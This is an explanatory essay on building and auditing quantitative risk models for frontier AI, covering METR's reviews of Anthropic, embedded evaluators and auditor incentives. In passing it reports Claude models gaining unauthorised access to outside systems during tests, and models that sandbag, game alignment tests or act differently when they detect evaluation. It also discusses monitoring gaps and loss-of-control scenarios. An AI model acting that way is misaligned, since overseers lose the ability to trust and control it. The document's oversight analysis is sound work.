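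The developer also supplies the estimate of how well its safeguards work. If the safeguards stop two-thirds of the AI assistance that attackers seek, the added loss in the example falls from $30 million to about $10 million. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the developer of a model that can carry out a whole network attack might have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. Checking a developer's claim about its safeguards would require data that mainly the developer has, such as how often its identity checks accept the wrong person.

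### Tests that understate capability

An AI model may do worse in a test than it would when used by an attacker. The testers may give it too little time or poor tools, or the model may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower the estimates in every scenario. Adding more scenarios wouldn't help, because they would all rely on the same test results.

If a model's score keeps rising as testers let it use more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the test may be understating what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that stopped at 10 million would have reported a true but misleading score. A regulator could require developers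 to report results at several budgets, including one that a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Dependence between steps

Suppose an attack has four steps, each of which succeeds against half of all targets. If the steps were independent, the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. But suppose half the targets have weak defences, against which each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half have strong defences, against which each step succeeds 10% of the time. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the attack as a whole succeeds about 33% of the time:

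½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

Simply multiplying the probabilities gave a result that was too low by a factor of five. The modeller can avoid this error by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have. If the first step succeeds, the target is probably weak, so the second step's probability of success rises from 50% to 82%. SaferAI asks its specialists for estimates in this form. A reviewer should worry when a modeller takes each step's success rate from a separate survey of all attacks and multiplies the averages.

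SaferAI treats its main factors as independent. A reader who commented on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that the number of attacks could soar if they became very profitable, while defenders would spend more as their losses grew. SaferAI agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that modelling such links would require more estimates from specialists, who might get them wrong. In the invented example, a link between success and the number of attacks raises the added loss from $30 million to $70 million, so the link seems worth at least a rough estimate.

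The same reader suggested asking specialists directly for the yearly damage, since they would take such effects into account. SaferAI answered that specialists find narrow questions easier and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cited a textbook's advice to break estimates into parts, but the studies behind that advice date from 1988 to 1996. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches on AI risks.

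*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts broad questions. Assuming no new AI-specific precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The paper notes that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated against real frequencies.

It is unclear which approach is more accurate. A step-by-step model suits divided responsibility better, because a reviewer can dispute one figure and ask whoever supplied it for evidence. Direct estimates are still an easy way to check the total. If specialists expect ten times as much damage as the model predicts, the modeller has probably left something out.

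### Uncertainty and updates

SaferAI's ranges reflect uncertainty about the average yearly damage. They don't properly capture rare, enormous losses, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. If 1 successful attack in 100 cost $5 billion instead of $50 million, the average cost of a successful attack would roughly double, and so would the added loss. Insurers are among those most likely to know about such cases, and about single events that hit many customers at once.

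Wisakanto and colleagues handle uncertainty by using broad bands instead of exact figures. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million, results of $15 million, $30 million and $70 million would all fall into it. The developer would gain less from shading its estimates, but the band can hide a fourfold increase in risk.

Risk models go out of date quickly. In 2025 SaferAI chose Cybench partly because the best AI models were still far from solving all of it. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best scores had reached about 93%, and they preferred the 32-step network attack. No AI model had completed that attack before 2026, but in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

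Developers can supply new test scores within days, but somebody also has to compare a risk model's predictions with real attacks. SaferAI has not yet done this. One of its risk models predicts a large increase in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens. But it would still be hard to tell how much of the increase a particular AI model had caused, because attackers' methods and AI abilities change at the same time.

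### Evidence gathered to support safety

A model can have good data for every step and still mislead if its builder looked mainly for reassuring evidence. Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper. One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. An official review found that the safety case would have revealed the fire risk if it had been done competently, but that those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

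An AI developer could fall into the same habit by repeating a worrying test until the result improves, while accepting a reassuring result the first time. A reviewer could look for several signs of this:

- Nearly every revision lowers the estimated risk.
- The developer has kept no record of the scenarios it rejected or why.
- Nobody had the job of arguing that the system was dangerous.

Leveson recommended trying to show that a system is unsafe. A developer could give that task to a separate team and reward it for finding problems. This would help, though the team would still work for a company that wanted to release the product.

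### Loss of control

Leveson also developed a method for finding how accidents could happen without any single part failing. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what should control the system, and asks how each control could be missing, wrong or late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this and two related methods to a fictional AI company whose AI agents write its code.

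They chose these methods because step-by-step estimation does not work for loss of control. Analysts have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of whether an AI model would try to escape control are immature. Suppose a monitoring system works as designed and raises an alarm within 30 minutes, but an AI agent can do serious damage in five. An analyst who looked only for broken parts would miss the danger, because neither system has malfunctioned.

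Carlucci and colleagues based their hypothetical company on public documents from real developers. They found no named person or body with the authority to pause or restrict the AI system's use, although they did find someone who could expand it early. Real companies may have filled this gap internally, but an outsider can't tell. The developer holds nearly all the relevant information about this risk, whereas for cyberattacks others hold much of it.

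The risk from biological weapons is also hard to quantify. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their cyber method to it and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. A regulator that required a precise figure for every risk would therefore get some figures based on very little evidence.

### Four possible builders

The best argument for having each developer build its own risk model is that it can do so before release, while the product is still easy to change. The developer knows its own safeguards and can update the risk model as soon as a test result changes. Its engineers would also learn where their system is dangerous, as a nuclear licensee's engineers do. Google has its own threat-intelligence business, though most AI developers have nothing similar. But a developer working alone sees only its own customers, and it gains from skewing several of the most important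 figures in its favor. Outside reviews, such as METR's of Anthropic, can correct some of these problems, but only after the developer has made the main choices.

A shared industry model would make better use of scarce specialists. If five developers each wanted human estimates for SaferAI's nine scenarios, they would need 45 panels in total, but a shared model would need nine. The companies could also pool usage records to notice an attacker who spreads the work across several AI models. However, they all benefit from low estimates, and the most cautious company might have to accept assumptions that the others prefer. Competition law could also limit what they share.

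An independent institute with no AI product to sell could supply common scenarios and baseline figures. Its work might also carry legal weight in Europe. Jan and Charbel (2025), in a post on the Alignment Forum, argue that outside researchers can raise the standard for companies because the EU's Code of Practice requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling. If someone published a better method and the European Commission's AI Office agreed that it was better, companies could have to use it. SaferAI already does much of this work and has begun partnerships with the Commission and several state AI institutes. The main difficulty for an independent institute is getting access to developers' test results and safeguard data. The institute could also become too attached to its own method.

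The regulator has the strongest case for building the model when the risk depends heavily on information that is secret or scattered across companies. It could require data from every developer, use intelligence about attackers, and add up the risk across companies. But it would need expensive specialists and would struggle to keep up with new releases. It might also defend its own model when a company challenged it, and it could have a stake in the result, as the sponsor of the WASH-1400 reactor study did.

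For cyberattacks, an institute working with government data seems best placed to build the common parts of the model. In the invented example, it would set the 200 attacks, the 0.5% baseline and the $50 million loss, and estimate how many more attacks AI would encourage. The developer would add its safeguards and any new scenario that its AI model made possible, and would have to justify the 0.8%. The developer could then skew far fewer figures, although the 0.8% is the one that depends most on its own tests.

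## Reviewing the model from outside

Suppose the developer in that example reports that its AI model raises the success rate of attacks on large companies from 0.5% to 0.8%, which adds $30 million a year to expected losses. An outsider could check this claim in at least four ways. People call all of them "reviews" or "audits", so a developer can truthfully announce an outside review even if the reviewer checked very little.

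| Question | Access needed | Likely time | What a favourable opinion does not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the developer follow its procedures? | Its framework, test logs and approval records; a few staff | One or two weeks | That the procedures are any good |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The full risk model, the results behind it, and staff who can explain both | Several weeks | That the evidence is accurate and complete |
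| Can an outsider reproduce the results? | The AI model, with and without safeguards; the test software and raw logs | One to three months | That the tests measure the right thing |
| Does an independent risk model give the same answer? | All of the above, plus usage records, safeguard data and outside data on attackers | Several months, then regular updates | That the two risk models don't share a mistake |

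The times are rough guesses for one kind of risk, since reviewers seldom publish how long they spent.

### From checking procedures to rebuilding the model

A *procedure check* compares what the developer did with what it promised. If its framework requires a test of hacking skills with a budget of 100 million tokens before each release, the reviewer looks for the log, the date and the signature of whoever had to approve the result. This catches a company that skips a test when a release is running late. It also suits laws like SB 53, which require large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a developer can pass by following a weak procedure. For example, FAA staff who later reviewed the certification of MCAS found that Boeing had broken no rules.

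In an *evidence review*, the reviewer asks how the developer got from its test scores to 0.8%. The developer may have consulted five specialists, whose estimates ran from 0.6% to 1.4%, and picked a figure near the bottom. In that case, the evidence supports an added loss of $10 million to $90 million, and the reviewer should object to the single figure of $30 million. The reviewer needs to interview staff as well as read files, because the reason for choosing 0.8% may not appear in any document. The reviewer still accepts the test scores without checking them.

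*Reproduction* requires less of that trust, because the reviewer runs the tests again. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, has noted that this may require the model's weights. She also warned that a better harness, the software that lets an AI model use tools and carry out tasks, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A reviewer who copies the developer's harness and token budget may therefore reproduce a score that understates what the model can do. The reviewer would learn more by repeating the test exactly and then trying to beat the score.

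OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its AI models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams used their own methods to look for skills including cyberattacks, laboratory work and deception. This testing is valuable, but it examines the AI model rather than the risk model, and somebody still has to estimate how much harm those skills could cause.

The most demanding option is an *independent risk model*, in which the reviewer chooses the scenarios and estimates each step, preferably before seeing the developer's answer. Suppose the reviewer's estimate is $70 million and the developer's is $30 million. The two sides can compare their inputs to find exactly where they disagree. They might find that the reviewer expects AI to raise the number of attacks from 200 a year to 300, while the developer left it at 200. If the two results match, the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems,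 because both sides may have used the same specialists and test scores. The NRC's own reactor models have a similar weakness, since much of their data comes from licensees.

No outsider seems to have built a full quantitative risk model of a frontier AI system from a developer's internal data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has come closest to an independent assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR ran its own tests and formed its own view of the risk at each company. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new releases.

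Simpler reviews are still necessary even when someone does a demanding one. A reviewer who builds an excellent independent model could easily miss that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

### How hard the reviewer is to fool

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), he and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly limited access, roughly like the better outside evaluations of the time. Higher levels require more time, more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, auditing is continuous and could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. Governments would want that assurance before relying on audits in a treaty. The paper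 recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

These levels mostly measure how far an outsider can trust a review's answer, whereas the four types of review differ in which question they answer. A regulator needs to specify both the level and the type. Suppose a reviewer reruns every test on a copy of the AI model that the developer prepared for the review, and the results match. The reproduction is thorough, but it provides low assurance because the reviewer can't rule out that customers get a different version.

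Current reviews are far below level 4. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them. Outside reviews are still valuable, but mainly for catching honest mistakes and wishful thinking.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

The fullest published examples of outside review are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updates* page lists five between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

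In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR later updated its review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make. The finding did not show that the risk was high, since a poorly supported claim can still be true. But METR's willingness to reject an argument makes its agreement on other occasions more informative.

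Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several kinds of risk, including misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

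A reviewer can examine the reasoning behind these phrases but can't compare them with a numerical risk threshold. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. If the misaligned model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is 2%:

5% × (1 − 0.6) = 2%

If the phrases mean 1% and 80%, the remaining risk is 0.2%. Two reviewers could agree with Anthropic's wording and still have risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

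*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's opinion. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

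They thought the risk was low mainly because the AI models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended aims). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

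A regulator who read only the summary "independent review finds risk low" could make a bad decision, because it omits why the risk is low. Safeguards may keep working on the next AI model, but the protection from low capability disappears as the developer builds more capable models. An opinion that rests on low capability should therefore expire when a substantially more capable model arrives. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests should raise an auditor's confidence less than the same behaviour in ordinary use.

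Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can "audit" this kind of risk yet. Companies seldom make standardised claims that a reviewer could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. These problems are a good reason not to treat METR's opinion as a certificate. But METR didn't need a settled method to judge that Anthropic's evidence was too weak for a confident conclusion.

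### How fast AI is speeding up research

METR went much further in its next project, when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for released and unreleased AI models, as well as data on training compute, headcount, staff surveys and internal AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

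The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year, the later rate would be about 19. Bot Mutiny lists the main estimates:

| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
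| Main calculation | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including AI models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range from other methods is wider than the confidence interval because the interval assumes that the main method is correct. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its AI models may be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

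Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the overall judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so some may not have agreed with it. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

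METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. The claim that "AI has doubled the pace of research" would then be true of the total speed-up but not of AI's share, so a threshold of this kind has to specify which one counts.

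In February, Anthropic had set its threshold for AI research at progress in one year that would previously have taken two. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

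A reviewer who only reproduced the calculation would have confirmed the public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the statement's "not yet" sounded much surer than the evidence allowed, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

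To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the version that contained its doubts. An evaluator with only the public report would probably have missed the problem. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of METR's work either. Readers have drawn large conclusions from the summary anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

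The November findings also weaken the October opinion. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, and capability is growing about twice as fast as before, that opinion will be out of date sooner than Anthropic's earlier progress suggested.

### What embedded reviewers may see

METR did the October review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a much closer arrangement. Six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, though it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic compares the six employees to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

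Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR. The company says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is best known for testing whether AI models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for investigating AI behaviour, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

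An agreed scope lets a specialist investigate in depth, and four organisations are less likely to all miss the same problem. But an assessor with a narrow assignment may not be able to follow a problem into another part of the company. The FAA had much of the relevant information about MCAS but had spread it among disconnected groups. Someone at one of OpenAI's assessors, or at a regulator, should be responsible for checking how the four sets of findings fit together. METR's presence at both companies may also help, since METR can notice when one omits a test that the other considers essential.

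### Why work inside the company

The best argument for embedding reviewers with the developer is that files contain only what somebody chose to write down. An employee can explain which result surprised the team, which test everyone distrusts, and who objected to the final wording. An outsider who reads a finished risk report may not know enough to ask about these things.

Reviewers working inside a company can also test its systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Descriptions of the monitoring systems would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities, because the designers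 didn't know about them.

Even preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. In August, while assembling raw transcripts that METR had requested, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

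### Why embedded reviewers may go easy

Reviewers who spend months with a company's staff may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and hesitate to embarrass them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

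The comparison with bank examiners is only partly reassuring. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. People he interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one said they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant to guard against the same problem.

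METR's record so far is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, it publicly contradicted the company on a sensitive question. But the relationship is new, and the pressure will be greater when an unfavourable opinion could delay a valuable release.

SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The staffing problem is real. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and six reviewers each reading 200 a day would need about 30 years to finish them. Reviewers therefore have to take samples or use AI, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review the flagged transcripts. METR mostly used its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. If those tokens were for Claude, METR partly relied on the company's own AI to examine the company.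 That is probably harmless for plotting test scores, but much less so for judging whether Claude can be trusted.

The objection that outside evaluators have less authority than bank examiners is also correct. A bank can't make its examiners leave, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is weaker than a legal right of entry. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

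Close access also creates a security risk, because a reviewer who holds several developers' secrets becomes an attractive target. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Embedding still seems worth these risks, since the main alternative is a reviewer who sees only what the developer prepares. Splitting the work could reduce the risks. The embedded team would collect evidence and look for problems, and colleagues who had never worked at the company would decide whether the evidence supported its conclusion. Rotating the embedded staff regularly would also help, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

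### Telling a real review from a nominal one

A regulator or journalist who reads that outsiders have reviewed a risk model could ask:

- Which of the four questions did the reviewer answer, and for which version of the AI model?
- Who chose the files, tests and employees that the reviewer saw?
- Which figures did the reviewer check against raw data, and which did it accept from the developer?
- Did the reviewer look for scenarios that the developer had left out?
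- Has this reviewer ever rejected a developer's conclusion, and what did the developer change as a result?
- If the reviewer agrees that the risk is low, does that depend on safeguards or on what the AI model can't yet do?
- What new result or new model would make the opinion out of date?

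## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

An auditor with full access to a developer's risk model may still soften its findings if the developer can hire a different auditor next year. In most industries, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. Strict auditors can therefore lose clients to lenient ones, even if nobody asks for a false report.

Suppose an invented audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If an unfavourable report gives it a 50% chance of losing the contract, honesty costs it $2 million on average. Now suppose a regulator rechecks one audit in five, a recheck exposes a false report half the time, and exposure costs the firm a licence worth $20 million. Dishonesty then also costs $2 million on average:

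1/5 × 1/2 × $20 million = $2 million

The regulator could make honesty the better choice for auditors by rechecking their work more often. It could also take the choice of auditor away from the developer, which would remove most of what an auditor stands to lose by being honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on this conflict. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to study 473 industrial plants, mostly textile factories. A court-ordered scheme required each plant to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

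The existing rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

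The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

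Near the end, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept particles from boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with a fifth of the engineers'.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

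Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme readings. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it often did so, or cut off the electricity, when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was willing to act on them.

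Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Because they introduced the four changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers over a longer period.

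AI audits differ because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney again. Credit ratings are a closer parallel, since a rating agency also judges a risk it can't observe directly. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. So the conflict of interest probably affects judgements as well as measurements, although this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment.

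### How American financial auditors are supervised

American public companies also hire and pay their own financial auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors under the act, but a committee of independent directors chooses them.

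The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. An audit firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

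Its inspectors still find many poor audits. They concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But AI auditors would probably do worse at first, because they lack the settled standards and large trained profession that financial auditors have.

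Inspection seems to improve audits. Because some countries used to block the board's inspectors, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. His 2016 study found that auditors open to inspection reported more problems at their clients. This result is consistent with the findings from Gujarat, though the study was not a randomised experiment.

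An inspector's staff can undermine inspections by revealing which audits will be checked. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator that rechecks audits would have to keep its selections secret, including from staff who might soon work for an auditor.

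### Who selects and who pays

If a developer's managers select the auditor, they can find someone who knows the technology and start the audit quickly, but they also have an incentive to pick the most lenient candidate. Giving the choice to independent directors weakens this incentive, but directors still have a duty to the company, and an unfavourable audit could delay a profitable release.

A regulator could assign auditors instead. Developers could then no longer replace an auditor for writing a strict report, but a regulator under political pressure might prefer lenient auditors too. Random assignment protects against that. It worked in Gujarat partly because any certified auditor could measure any plant's pollution, but an AI auditor who specializes in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. An AI regulator could therefore choose at random among the auditors qualified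 to assess a particular risk. It would also need to let a developer object to an auditor that works for a competitor.

The way auditors are paid can also give developers influence over them. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops developers from paying more for a favourable audit, but a developer that pays its auditor directly can still refuse to renew the contract. Paying auditors from a central pool, funded by a charge on all developers, removes that option if the regulator also selects the auditor. A developer that chose its own auditor could still look for a lenient one.

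The regulator would then have to set the fee. A fixed fee was practical in Gujarat because audits were similar. The cost of an AI audit depends on the number of risks, the computing power the tests need and how much the developer cooperates, so a fixed fee could encourage auditors to do as little as possible. Paying for hours and computing costs would avoid this, though auditors might then do more work than necessary. Funding audits from taxes would make auditors independent of developers but expose them to budget cuts.

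### Who licenses and who rechecks

A licence keeps out firms with no relevant skills and gives the others something to lose. It can also protect established firms from competition, or tie auditors to methods that soon go out of date. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, but these did little good while nobody checked their readings. For AI, it would make sense to license different kinds of work separately, because an accounting firm may be able to verify that a developer ran the tests it promised but unable to judge whether those tests measure anything useful.

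Rechecking auditors' work is probably the more valuable half of supervision. A state evaluator or a second audit firm could rerun some of the tests, interview the same employees and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. A rival firm would have the skills, but it might be too lenient because the competitor could recheck its work next year, or too harsh because it hopes to take the client.

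There would also be few audits to recheck. If ten developers each had one audit a year, a regulator that rechecked a fifth of the audits would look at only two a year, and an auditor with a single client might go years without a recheck. The regulator could instead recheck one randomly chosen part of every audit, such as the estimate of how well safeguards work against cyberattacks.

Since no recheck can reveal the true probability of a catastrophe, a regulator could also plant errors, as SaferAI did to test its reviewer. The regulator could arrange with a developer to falsify a few figures in the files an auditor receives, then correct them before anyone relied on the audit. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper that proposes a similar contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Falsifying figures only tests whether an auditor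 notices wrong numbers, so the regulator would also have to remove a scenario to test whether the auditor notices a missing one.

### How often auditors rotate and what else they sell

Rotating auditors, like rotating embedded reviewers, keeps them from growing too close to a client. It also means a successor will look at the previous auditor's work. But each change takes time and lets more people learn the developer's secrets.

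American law requires the lead partner on a financial audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of rotating firms too, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it. The European Union generally requires large companies to change firms after ten years. In Gujarat, a three-year limit failed to keep auditors honest, presumably because a lenient auditor could always find another plant to audit.

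Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year when audits are complicated. About three years seems reasonable for AI, with team members' terms ending at different times so that someone always knows the developer. Ten years would be far too long in an industry whose main products change several times a year.

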